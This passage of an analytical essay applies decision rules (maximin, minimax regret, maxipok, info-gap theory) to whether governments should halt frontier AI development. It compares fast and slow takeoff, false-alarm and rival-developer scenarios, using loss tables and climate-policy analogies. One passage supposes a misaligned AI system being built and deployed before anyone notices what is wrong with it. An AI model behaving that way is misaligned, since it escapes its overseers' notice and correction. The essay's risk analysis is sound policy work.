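| Option | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | False alarm | Rival overtakes | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 95 | 95 |
| Wait for one more round of evidence | 80 | 10 | 2 | 50 | 80 |
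| Continue regardless | 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

Halting loses 95 in the new state because a takeoff happens anyway, under a developer who takes fewer precautions. Waiting loses 50 and continuing loses 40, assuming a careful developer who keeps its lead can prevent some of the damage.

The maximin choice is now to wait, even if the rival scenario is very unlikely. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for a fast takeoff, 30% for a slow one, 19% for a false alarm and 1% for the rival. The expected loss is then about 21 for halting and 44 for waiting, but the maximin choice is still to wait because the worst-case loss is 95 for halting and 80 for waiting.

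Whether planning for the worst case favors a halt therefore depends on which catastrophes people count. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of error for governments deciding whether to sign a treaty against superintelligence. Wrongly refusing leads to extinction, while governments that wrongly halt forgo economic, military, scientific and medical benefits for their countries, which may also fall behind countries that don't sign or don't comply. Maximin favors signing because only refusal can end in extinction on that list. Someone who thinks a non-signatory could build a lethal superintelligence would have to list extinction as a possible consequence of signing too.

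*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that premise but concludes that the halt must be global and enforced, because anyone who builds superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone. That amounts to removing the fourth column before deciding. If the enforcement works, the 95 falls back towards 20 and halting is again the maximin choice. But enforcement could still fail, and a strict maximin reasoner has to include that state however well designed the treaty is.

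*Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts a similar puzzle in environmental policy from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover without help or die regardless. The lake's death counts as a loss of 12, and the harm from iron in animals' drinking water as a loss of 5. Treating the lake could therefore lose 17 if it dies anyway, while doing nothing could lose at most 12. Under maximin, the better choice is to leave the lake alone, which Hansson considers the precautionary choice. Similarly, if a halt to AI fails, the world loses the benefits of AI and still suffers the catastrophe.

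Gilboa and Schmeidler's version is less sensitive to remote possibilities. If the probability of a fast takeoff still ranges from 5% to 30%, that of a slow one stays at 30%, and the set also includes models in which the rival has some probability, halting remains the choice until the rival's probability can reach about 29%. Merely mentioning the rival no longer settles the matter, though people can still argue about whether 29% is too high.

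### When defenders accept maximin

Hardly anyone defends maximin as a rule for every decision. The philosopher John Rawls, its most famous defender, used it for a very unusual choice, in which people pick the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought that three conditions make the rule rational:

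- There is no basis for estimating probabilities, or only a very insecure one.
- The safe option guarantees an acceptable result, and the chooser cares relatively little about gaining more.
- Every other option could lead to results that the chooser could not accept.

Rawls later wrote that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor part in the case for maximin and that the other two conditions are crucial. It also matters that the choice is final, because maximin is a poor rule for people who can recover their losses and choose again.

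The economist John Harsanyi objected that under complete uncertainty it is more rational to treat every possibility as equally likely. The result still depends on which states are listed. With the three original states, halting has the lowest average loss, at 20. Adding the rival raises halting's average to 38.75, above waiting's 35.5, so it changes the recommendation under Harsanyi's method, as it does under maximin.

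Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into what he calls a core precautionary principle, which says that people should take precautions against the worst case when those conditions hold. He added that the threats must be "realistic", to exclude catastrophes that someone has merely imagined. Gardiner thinks that climate change fits, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that one principle captures people's intuitions about such cases, and argues that a few practices from navigation capture them better.

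A halt easily meets some of these conditions. Nobody has reliable probabilities for a takeoff, most people would find extinction unacceptable, and METR's findings make a takeoff a credible threat. But the threat from the rival is also credible, because the leading developer is only a few months ahead. If the rival can overtake whoever halts, the safe option doesn't guarantee an acceptable result, and Rawls's argument for maximin fails.

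Even if everyone joins, a halt may not meet the condition that little is lost. People would keep the AI models they already have, so a pause of a few months might only delay new products and some research. But the 2025 treaty proposal allows for a halt of decades, which it acknowledges may seem extreme. It says a pause of five years or so might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A short halt more easily meets the condition that little is lost, while a long one is more likely to secure the acceptable minimum. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treats never launching as itself fatal for people alive today, so readers persuaded by it would see the loss from a long halt as enormous.

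Another reading of the condition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Jonathan Aldred, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can compensate for them. On this reading, even an expensive halt would qualify, provided it worked and did not itself lead to such an outcome.

International law offers a weaker standard, the precautionary principle, which began in environmental protection and later spread to public health and dangerous technologies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to the existential threat from AI. In the principle's best-known form, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Governments therefore can't dismiss a halt just because the evidence for a takeoff is incomplete, but they still have to decide whether a halt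 would be cost-effective.

### Sunstein's test

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long studied when regulators should follow maximin. His *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) uses AI as one of its main examples. He asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. If no one does, the case for aggressive regulation might rest on maximin.

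Sunstein goes through four objections to the rule and rejects two. One is that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow it. He replies that this assumes the probabilities are available, when the problem is that they aren't. The other is that true uncertainty doesn't exist, because people's choices always reveal some probabilities. He points out that his two Labradors also make choices that imply probabilities, but nobody would conclude that the dogs never face uncertainty. Being able to infer a probability from someone's behaviour doesn't mean they ought to act on it.

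He gives more weight to the objection that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often at least say that a risk is between 1% and 5%, and may then be able to compare costs and benefits across that range. In the loss table, someone who is sure that the probability of a fast takeoff is between 1% and 5% doesn't need maximin, because waiting has the lower expected loss at every probability in that range.

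Sunstein also worries that the argument is trivial. If people can avoid a catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, they should do so, and they need no special principle to tell them that. But real precautions are expensive. He writes that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. A society that spent heavily to remove every conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left to address dangers that are terrible but less than catastrophic, including those with a 90% chance of happening.

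Sunstein proposes asking two questions rather than following a fixed rule. The first is how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and the second is what people would lose by avoiding it. He thinks regulators can often answer both without probabilities. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and the safe option gives up nothing of great value. This supports a halt in the three-state table, where the worst case is 20 for halting and 80 for waiting, and halting never gives up more than 20. With the rival included, the worst case is 95 for halting and 80 for waiting. That difference of 15 is small compared with the 60 that halting saves in a fast takeoff, or the 45 that waiting saves if the rival is real. Waiting is still the maximin choice, but Sunstein's test gives little reason to follow maximin here.

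His own conclusion is more cautious than these objections suggest. He admits that no simple rule covers the hardest cases, and he warns regulators not to forget the best cases, which may include miracles. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, when catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that people may take too many precautions as a result. In the case of a halt, people disagree about whether waiting for one more round of evidence would be imprudent.

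Others give weight to the worst case without letting it alone decide. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for doing this, a dislike of unknown probabilities and a readiness to give worse outcomes extra attention even when the probabilities are known. The paper favours the second as a basis for precaution, but shows how either can support giving worst cases more weight without ignoring everything else. A simple version scores each option by a weighted average of its expected loss and its worst loss. With the three original states at 10%, 30% and 60%, waiting has an expected loss of 12.2 and a worst loss of 80. Anyone who gives the worst loss a weight of more than about 12% would halt, so fairly mild caution is enough to reverse the expected-value answer.

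### When both worst cases are extinction

The forum essay *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, which found a tie between pausing and continuing AI, compares the severity of the worst cases, not their number. For example, taking a medicine may bring pain, expense and a longer hospital stay, but refusing it has the more severe worst case, even though death is its only bad result.

In the essay's worst case for continuing AI development, people build, deploy and use a misaligned system before anyone notices what is wrong with it. If responsible developers pause, reckless ones may build such a system anyway. When the pause ends, the responsible developers may also release everything they have accumulated, leaving little time to handle it carefully. The essay rates these two worst cases as equally severe, which produces the tie.

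The build-up of unreleased work is mainly a problem if releases are suspended while development continues, because halting development would leave much less to release at the end. The point about reckless developers is the stronger part of the argument. It is the same case as the rival in the fourth column, but with the loss raised to 100.

Ties of this kind are common because extinction is at the bottom of the scale. Once an option has any route to extinction, its worst loss is 100, and more routes or likelier ones don't change that. If halting lost 100 to the rival and waiting lost 100 in a fast takeoff, all three options in the table would tie, whatever the other entries were. *Against Maxipok*, by the research group Forethought, describes an assumption that encourages such ties. The assumption, which it calls Dichotomy, is that futures divide sharply into very good ones and existential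 catastrophes. If some disasters leave survivors who can rebuild, a finer scale may separate worst cases that people had treated as equally bad, but it won't break the tie if both options can end in extinction.

One way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst losses, but as with robust satisficing, the result then depends on how people divide up the states. In the tied table, the next-worst losses are 20 for halting, 50 for waiting and 100 for continuing, so halting wins. If people instead list two possible rivals as separate states, halting has two losses of 100 and waiting only one, so waiting wins. Plain maximin doesn't have this flaw, because copying a column doesn't change the largest loss in any row.

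Comparing the likelihood of extinction works better than comparing the severity of the worst cases. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, as Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* explains it, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone without a single probability can apply it to a set of models. Suppose the models put the chance of extinction at 2% to 15% after a halt and at 5% to 40% if development continues. The worst cases are equally severe, but the rule favours a halt because its highest chance of extinction is 15%, compared with 40% for continuing. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a loss of 1 for extinction and 0 for anything else, a kind of all-or-nothing loss that Wald also considered. If the models allowed a 45% chance of extinction after a halt, because a rival was reckless and close behind, the rule would favour continuing.

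Forethought rejects maxipok as a general guide, arguing that many other ways of improving the long-run future rival reducing existential risk in expected value. That objection has less force against using maxipok only to break ties between options that both have extinction as their worst case. The ranges are hard to justify because they come from the same disputed evidence as any single estimate.

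Reversibility is another reason to choose one option over an equally dangerous one. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* recommends choosing a direction that leaves room to switch. It also recommends trying to make each worst case less severe, through testing and staged release if development continues, or through agreements and safety tools during a pause. Governments can lift a halt that turns out to be unnecessary, but they may be unable to stop a takeoff once it starts. This favours halting only if they can also resume development in time when a rival ignores the halt. In the four-state table, halting would again be the maximin choice if a government could detect the rival and restart soon enough to cut its loss from 95 to below 80.

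## What does minimising the largest regret recommend?

When the table included a rival, maximin rejected a halt because halting could lose 95 and waiting at most 80. But if a rival is about to overtake, even the best option loses 40, so no decision can prevent that part of the loss. Minimax regret excludes it by comparing each option only with the best option in the same state.

The rule comes from Leonard Savage, whose axioms are also the main argument for expected value. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, measures the error in a decision as the gap between what a person gets and what they could have got by knowing the true state in advance. If L(a, s) is again the loss from option a in state s, the regret is

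R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min_b L(b, s),

where b runs through all the available options. The rule is to

choose a to minimise maxₛ R(a, s).

Savage disliked the word "regret", partly because it suggests that people find out what they missed. After a halt they probably wouldn't, because nobody could observe how the takeoff would have gone.

Each entry in the regret table is the corresponding entry in the loss table minus the smallest loss in its column. The smallest loss is 20 in a fast takeoff (from halting now), 10 in a slow takeoff (from waiting), 0 in a false alarm (from continuing) and 40 if a rival overtakes (also from continuing).

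| Option | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | False alarm | Largest of these three | Rival overtakes | Largest of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 55 | 55 |
| Wait for one more round of evidence | 60 | 0 | 2 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Continue regardless | 80 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

With the three original states, halting has the lowest maximum regret, so minimax regret recommends halting, as maximin does. With the rival included, halting still has the lowest maximum regret, at 55 against 60 for the next-best option, but maximin now recommends waiting.

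The rules disagree because there are some losses that no option avoids. Calculating regret subtracts these, which takes 40 off halting's worst loss but only 20 off waiting's. Suppose a rival were 20 points less dangerous whichever option was chosen, so that the losses in that column were 75, 30 and 20. Maximin would then switch from waiting to halting, but the regrets would stay the same because the differences between the options wouldn't change.

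Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, see this as a reason for planners to prefer regret. Someone deciding how much electricity-generating capacity Britain needs may have to consider a future in which homes switch to hydrogen heating. The hydrogen infrastructure would be expensive whatever the planner built, but its cost could still determine the decision under a rule that minimises the worst cost. They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely states, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimised the worst cost and only about 4% lower, at 0.329, when they minimised the largest regret.

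Minimax regret also sets a lower limit than maximin on how much a halt may lose. Suppose a halt loses the same amount c in all three original states. Halting then has a regret of c in a false alarm, and waiting has a regret of 80 − c in a fast takeoff, so minimax regret recommends halting if c is below 40. Maximin does so if c is below 80. Under expected value, with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% for the three states, the limit is 12.2.

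Like maximin, though, the rule ignores how likely the states are. For someone who assigns probabilities of 89% to a false alarm, 10% to a slow takeoff and 1% to a fast one, waiting has an expected loss of 3.6, but minimax regret still recommends halting, which loses 20. Savage gives the example of an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The rule recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to take the bet, though nearly everyone at the time would gladly have bet against it.

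Savage thought the rule most acceptable when the largest regret is small compared with the possible losses from the other serious options. Anyone who follows the rule can then tell critics that the error can't exceed that small amount, a guarantee the critics can't give for their own favourite. In the three-state table, this is a good argument for halting, which has a largest regret of 20 against 60 for waiting. With the rival included, the figures are 55 and 60, so the argument is very weak.

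Someone who can narrow the probabilities to a range can minimise the largest *expected* regret over that range, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler did with expected loss. If a fast takeoff has a probability of 5% to 30% and a slow one 30%, the largest expected regret is 16 for halting and 18.8 for waiting, so the rule recommends halting. Both ends of the range matter, because expected regret is largest at the bottom of the range for halting and at the top for waiting. If the range is 5% to 22% instead, the figures are 16 and 14.2, so the rule recommends waiting. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would still recommend halting, because 22% is above its break-even probability of 20%.

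### Learning from evidence

Savage objected to maximin mainly because it can make evidence worthless. Suppose someone is about to climb a ladder that may be defective. A new ladder costs 1. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. A maximin reasoner throws the old ladder away whatever any test shows, because even a small chance of using a defective one is worse than a certain loss of 1. But throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2. If a free test is right 95% of the time, using the ladder only when it passes has a largest regret of 0.45, so minimax regret favours relying on the test.

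The same is true of a halt. Suppose a government had a free, immediate test for whether a fast takeoff had begun, and the test was right 90% of the time in each of the three original states. If the government halts on a positive result and otherwise waits, its average loss in a fast takeoff is 26. Halting regardless loses only 20, so a maximin reasoner ignores the test, and would ignore any test that could miss a fast takeoff. Someone who minimises the largest regret does much better by following the test, which cuts that regret from 20 to 6.

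Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove a more general result in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. They consider a policy-maker who must decide what share of a population gets a new policy, using data that could not settle whether the policy works, even with an unlimited amount of it. In their main example, the data come from trials in other countries, and the effect at home may differ from the effect in the most similar country by up to a known amount. Under fairly general conditions, keeping the status quo is optimal for a maximin policy-maker whatever the trials show.

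A policy-maker who minimises the largest regret uses the data. If the differences between countries may be large relative to the sampling error, one optimal rule is to reject the policy when the estimated effect is clearly negative and adopt it for everyone when it is clearly positive. In between, the rule applies the policy to a share of the population that rises steadily with the estimate.

Evidence about a takeoff has a similar limitation, since more precise measurements of past acceleration won't show whether it will compound. Economists call this an identification problem, one that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out that only a different kind of data or further assumptions can solve such a problem, and that stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible. So a government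 that waits for one more round of evidence should ask whether it will be a new kind of evidence.

When the data leave enough unresolved, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and they can recommend quite different shares for the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest using the one that splits the population least often. Statisticians have also found cases in which minimax regret ignores the data, though Montiel Olea and colleagues think this is a more serious problem for maximin in realistic decisions.

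### Half a halt

Splitting a population between two policies reduces the largest regret because it limits the damage from either mistake. A partial halt might do the same. Suppose a policy combines a share h of halting with a share 1 − h of waiting, and its loss is the average of their losses, weighted by those shares. Its regret is 60(1 − h) in a fast takeoff and 2 + 18h in a false alarm. The largest regret is lowest where these are equal, at an h of about 74%. It is then 15.4, compared with 20 for a full halt. With the rival included, the best mixture is about 48% halting, which cuts the largest regret from 55 to 31.4.

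Mixing doesn't improve expected value, since the average of two expected losses can't be lower than the smaller one. But maximin sometimes favours a mixture. With the rival included, a 29% halt lowers the worst loss from 80 to about 63. In the three-state table, maximin favours a full halt because mixing in any waiting increases the loss in a fast takeoff.

The economist Charles Manski has long argued for policies of this kind. Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty*, considers a planner who can give some people treatment A and others treatment B without knowing which is better. Giving everyone A risks a mistake that affects the whole population, and so does giving everyone B. Splitting the population guarantees that some people get the worse treatment but limits how many. If M_A is the most by which A could turn out better and M_B the most by which B could, the largest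 regret is smallest when the share receiving B is

M_B / (M_A + M_B).

With two treatments and real doubt about which is better, this share is never 0 or 1, but with three or more, the best policy may be to give everyone the same treatment.

Halting can be better than waiting by up to 60 and worse by up to 18, so Manski's formula gives a 77% halt. The 74% figure is lower because its calculation also includes the option of continuing regardless, which is best in a false alarm and so raises the regret of halting in that case.

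But Manski's planner has many patients to divide between treatments, while a government has only one world in which to halt or wait. One way to mix the two options is a lottery with a 74% chance of a full halt and a 26% chance of waiting. The losses then mix in proportion by definition, but the regret of 15.4 is only an average over the draw. If the government draws "wait", its regret in a fast takeoff is still 60. It is hard to imagine a government defending that choice afterwards.

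The other way is a real partial halt, which stops some developers or some kinds of work. Its losses need not be a proportional mix of the losses from halting and not halting. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that the usual calculation assumes no spillovers between people who get a policy and people who don't. A halt that covered three-quarters of the frontier developers would have large spillovers, because researchers and chips could move to the remaining quarter, and one developer is enough for a takeoff. If such a halt lowered the loss in a fast takeoff only from 80 to 60, its regret there would be 40, twice the largest regret of a full halt. To do better than a full halt in the three-state table, a partial halt must keep its loss below 40 in a fast takeoff, 30 in a slow one and 20 in a false alarm.

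A partial halt could also prevent a more than proportional share of the damage. If most of the danger came from a few very large training runs, stopping only those might prevent most of the damage and preserve most of the benefits. The choice of which activities to stop therefore matters more than the share stopped.

Fairness may matter too. Manski models planners' dislike of treating similar people differently as a fixed penalty, which can make it better to treat everyone alike. In the three-state table, a penalty above 4.6 would make a full halt better than the 74% mixture. Companies that had to stop while their competitors carried on would probably want the penalty set higher than that.

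Splitting patients between two treatments also lets doctors see how both work and adjust the shares for the next group. A partial halt could provide some useful evidence, for instance on whether inspectors can verify that training runs have stopped, but it would reveal much less about what the halted developers would have built.

### The least favourable prior

Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but the mixture it recommends is also optimal for someone with a particular set of them. Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 23%, a false alarm 77% and a slow takeoff zero. Halting and waiting then both have an expected regret of 15.4, and continuing has a higher one, so no policy can have an expected regret below 15.4. A policy's largest regret is at least as high as its expected regret, so no policy can have a largest regret below 15.4 either. Statisticians call such probabilities the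 least favourable prior, because the lowest achievable expected regret is higher under them than under any others.

Savage uses this argument in a puzzle about three coins, which are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. A player has to guess which kind is the odd one out, and loses 8 for a wrong guess and 1 for looking at a coin. Without looking, the player can do no better than guess by tossing a fair coin, for an average loss of 4. If the player looks at one coin chosen at random and guesses that the odd one is of the other kind, the guess is wrong a third of the time, for an average loss of 3⅔ including the 1 for looking. There are six possible states, because any of the three coins may be the odd one and it may be a penny or a dime. Savage gives each state the same weight and shows that no strategy then has an average loss below 3⅔.

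The least favourable prior is stranger in the decision about a halt than in the coin puzzle, where equal weights are quite natural. The 23% is the familiar break-even probability for someone who thinks a slow takeoff is impossible, but hardly anyone believes the other two figures. With the rival included, the prior gives 43% to a fast takeoff, 57% to the rival and nothing to the remaining states. These numbers come from the losses and the available options, not from evidence about AI. A minister who adopted the mixture would be acting like someone who believed these probabilities.

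This supports one of Anderson and Zachary's main criticisms. Planners use minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities, but the result may depend on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. If a planner has n quantities to set, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. In the three-state table, the planner sets only the share of halting, and the fast takeoff and the false alarm determine it. Raising halting's loss in a slow takeoff from 20 to 30 would leave the answer at 74%.

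### An option nobody would choose

The most common objection to minimax regret is that an option can affect the decision without being chosen. Suppose someone proposes a sprint, in which the leading developer puts all its resources into staying ahead. It loses 100 in either kind of takeoff, 5 in a false alarm and 20 if a rival is about to overtake. Adding the sprint lowers the smallest possible loss with a rival from 40 to 20, so the regret of every other option in that column rises by 20.

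| Option | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | False alarm | Rival overtakes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 0 | 10 | 20 | 75 | 75 |
| Wait for one more round of evidence | 60 | 0 | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Continue regardless | 80 | 90 | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Sprint | 80 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 90 |

The sprint has a largest regret of 90, so the rule doesn't recommend it. But halting's largest regret has risen from 55 to 75, so the rule now recommends waiting instead of halting.

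This violates a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If someone prefers halting to waiting, adding a new option may lead them to choose that option, but it should not make them prefer waiting to halting. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. Neither maximin nor expected value has this problem, because adding a row to the loss table does not change any other row's worst or average loss. Anderson and Zachary add that using minimax regret to compare options two at a time can produce a cycle, in which each option beats the next and the last beats the first.

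They worry most about manipulation. When a planner chooses between projects from several firms, a firm might propose one it doesn't expect to win in order to make a competitor's look worse. Similarly, anyone who wanted a government to wait instead of halting would have a reason to get the sprint onto the official list of options, and wouldn't have to persuade anybody to support it.

One could reply that the sprint is relevant. If it is available, a country that halts and is overtaken loses 95 when it could have lost 20 by sprinting, so its regret is larger than in the original table. This is reasonable if the government would seriously have considered a sprint, but if it would have rejected one in every circumstance, the regret is measured against something that was never going to happen. Planners could therefore agree on which options are serious before calculating regrets, though people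 who want a particular result will then argue about which options to include.

The sprint also matters when mixtures are allowed. If losses mix in proportion, the policy that minimises the largest regret is now about 47% halting, 39% sprinting and 14% waiting. A government that treated this mixture as a lottery would be almost as likely to race ahead with AI development as to stop it. The mixture makes no sense as a partial halt, because a country can't do both at once.

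The economist Jörg Stoye, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on partial identification, has defended the rule more formally. His *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) treats violations of independence as a sign that a person perceives ambiguity. Someone with a single set of probabilities has no reason to change their choice when the sprint becomes an option, so a person who does change it may be unsure of the odds. This explains the behaviour but doesn't show that it is wise.

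Stoye also replaces the independence condition with two weaker ones. Under the first, if no option's result depends on the state, adding another such option must not change the choice unless the person chooses the new one. Under the second, adding an option that is never strictly the best in any state must not change the choice. In Anderson and Zachary's account, these are two of eight axioms, and anyone who satisfies all eight must be following minimax regret.

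The condition on options that are never strictly the best helps protect against manipulation. If the sprint lost 45 to a rival instead of 20, continuing would be at least as good as the sprint in every state, so adding the sprint would change nothing. *Maximin Safety* (2015), a paper on a related rule, points out that the condition also excludes the decoy effect, in which people switch to an option because a clearly inferior version of it has been added. Adding the sprint can change the choice from halting to waiting only if the sprint loses less than 35 when a rival overtakes, and a government can ask for evidence of that.

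A related rule, maximin safety, measures each option's margin over the worst available option in each state, rather than its shortfall from the best, and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. The smallest margin is 18 for waiting and 0 for every other option, with or without the rival, so the rule recommends waiting. The choice between halting and waiting can therefore depend on whether people compare themselves with the best or the worst they could have done.

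Every rule gives up something, but minimax regret keeps a strong form of the axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened: if a person mixes all the options with the same further option in the same proportions, their choice should not change. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) lists this strong form among Stoye's axioms. Maximin can violate it, and in effect did so when a change that affected all the options equally reversed its recommendation. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares the axioms behind each rule, and only expected value satisfies both this one and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it requires probabilities.

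The 2013 paper also proposes a compromise in which people weight each probability model's regret by how plausible they find the model. In the table with the sprint, multiplying the regrets under "rival overtakes" by any weight below 0.8 would make halting the recommended choice again. People would have to agree on the weights, but they may find it easier to agree that a scenario deserves less than full weight than to agree on its probability.

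### Evidence from climate policy

Economists have tried these rules on climate change, where experts also disagree about both models and values. Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017) compared maximin with minimax regret in *Climate Policies Under Climate Model Uncertainty*. They combined one model of the world economy with four accounts of how emissions affect temperature. Three came from well-known climate-economy models called DICE, PAGE and FUND. The fourth represented climate sceptics and assumed that burning fossil fuels causes no warming, which they describe as contrary to all scientific evidence. They worked out the best policy under each account and tested how it performed under the other three. They also tested a policy of doing nothing.

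| Policy | Initial carbon price, dollars per tonne of carbon | Largest regret, all four accounts | Largest regret without the sceptical account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best under DICE | 76 | 0.273 | 0.042 |
| Best under PAGE | 47 | 0.132 | 0.054 |
| Best under FUND | 51 | 0.148 | 0.039 |
| Best under the sceptical account | 0 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 4.927 | 4.927 |

The regrets are in the model's units of welfare. Maximin selected the policy designed for DICE, because that model had the strongest warming and so the worst outcomes. Minimax regret selected the cheaper policy designed for PAGE, because an expensive policy would be wasteful if the sceptics were right. Without the sceptical account, it selected the policy designed for FUND. Including that account, which the researchers considered false, therefore changed the recommendation, but only from 51 dollars to 47. Both rules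 clearly ruled out doing nothing.

In this case minimax regret was less cautious than maximin. Rezai and van der Ploeg describe its caution as moderate and maximin's as substantial. This order can reverse, however. When the loss table includes a rival, minimax regret recommends halting, while maximin recommends waiting.

Manski reports a larger exercise from 2022, with Stephen DeCanio and Alan Sanstad, which also covered a disagreement about values. They combined six climate models, in which each trillion tonnes of carbon causes between about 1.6°C and 2.4°C of warming, with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year. The discount rate determines how much future damage counts today, and a low one favours fast and deep cuts in emissions. It depends partly on forecasts of economic growth and partly on what people think they owe to later generations. Each of the 42 combinations had its own best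 path for cutting emissions. The researchers added a policy of no cuts, making 43 policies, and calculated the regret of each under every combination.

They repeated the calculation for nine settings of the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. In all nine, the policy that minimised the largest regret was designed for a discount rate of 2%, near but not at the cautious end of the range, and for one of the three models with the most warming. With these policies, even if the most sensitive model was right, temperatures peaked less than 2°C above their early twentieth-century level in seven of the nine settings, and at about 2.7°C in the worst one. The model was deliberately simple. Its planner chose a path once and never revised it, whereas a government deciding about a halt would recalculate its regrets as evidence came in.

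DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad suggest that minimax regret could help people with different values to agree. If each state stands for one group's view of the world, the rule limits how much worse any group thinks the chosen policy is than its own first choice. In the three-state table, people convinced of a fast takeoff and people convinced of a false alarm would each put this shortfall at 15.4 for the 74% halt, if losses really did mix in proportion. Those who expected a false alarm would put it at 20 for a full halt, and those who expected a fast takeoff would put it at 60 for waiting. The rule gives every view on the list the same protection, however few people hold it and however weak the evidence for it, so a group could gain influence by taking a more extreme position.

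## How wrong can the estimates be before a plan fails?

Adding one extreme scenario can change what maximin or minimax regret recommends, so people who use these rules have to agree on how bad things could get. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for cases where they can't agree. The analyst starts with a best estimate, works out how wrong it could be before each option becomes unacceptable, and prefers the option that tolerates the largest error.

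An info-gap analysis has three parts, according to Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?*. The first is a model of uncertainty, made up of nested sets that each contain every value within some distance α of the estimate. The analyst doesn't need to know how large the true error is. The second part is a model of what each option leads to, and the third is a requirement that the result must meet.

In the three-state table, let p be the probability of a fast takeoff, with a best estimate of 10%. If the slow takeoff stays at 30%, any error in p moves probability between "fast takeoff" and "false alarm". The set for an error of size α is then

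U(α) = all p from 0 to 0.7 with |p − 0.1| ≤ α.

Write E(a, p) for the expected loss of option a, and L_c for the highest expected loss that the decision-maker will accept. The robustness of the option is

α̂(a, L_c) = the largest α for which E(a, p) ≤ L_c at every p in U(α).

The highest expected loss of waiting within U(α) is 12.2 + 78α, so the robustness of waiting is (L_c − 12.2)/78. Halting loses 20 whatever p is, so it is acceptable at every p if L_c is at least 20 and at no p if L_c is lower.

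| Highest acceptable expected loss | Error that waiting tolerates | Error that halting tolerates | More robust option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | none | fails | wait |
| 15 | 3.6 points | fails | wait |
| 19 | 8.7 points | fails | wait |
| 20 | 10 points | any | halt |
| 25 | 16.4 points | any | halt |
| 59 or more | any | any | tie |

On a graph of highest expected loss against α, halting is a flat line at 20 and waiting is a line that climbs from 12.2. They cross at an error of 10 points, where p reaches the break-even probability of 20%. In info-gap theory, the decision-maker chooses a limit on the loss instead of comparing the break-even probability with an estimate. The recommendation switches from waiting to halting when that limit reaches 20.

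The stricter limit favours waiting because only waiting can have an expected loss below 20. A government that insists on less than 20 therefore has to gamble on waiting, while one that can accept a loss of 20 can guarantee it by halting today.

Two governments with the same evidence and the same estimate could therefore act at different times because one set its limit at 19 and the other at 21. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) treats this as a general feature of decisions under uncertainty, because the right choice depends on what people need. Sometimes the need is explicit, as when a regulator requires a failure rate below one in a million per year. No regulator has set such a figure for an AI takeoff, so anyone who wanted to halt on a particular date could choose a limit that produced that date.

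A limit also treats all failures alike, however far they exceed it. With a limit of 19, info-gap theory favours waiting, because halting always exceeds the limit. But halting exceeds it by only 1, whereas waiting could exceed it by 40 if the probability of a fast takeoff were really 70%.

The theory has a second measure, opportuneness, which concerns results one hopes for instead of results one requires. It is the smallest error in the estimates that would allow a better result than expected. For example, an expected loss of 8 from waiting becomes possible if the estimate of 10% is 5.4 points too high, while halting offers no such prospect. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to choose between equally robust options. In the bottom row of the table, that would favour waiting.

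### When the result of halting is uncertain too

Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often the one more likely to meet the requirement, even though the robustness calculation uses no probabilities of error. His simplest case has one option with a known result and another that looks better but is uncertain. If the known result meets the requirement, choosing it is certain to succeed. If it doesn't, choosing it is certain to fail, so the other option is at least as likely to succeed. The three-state table has this structure, with halting as the known option. Ben-Haim (2010) cites theorems that extend the result to other cases under particular conditions.

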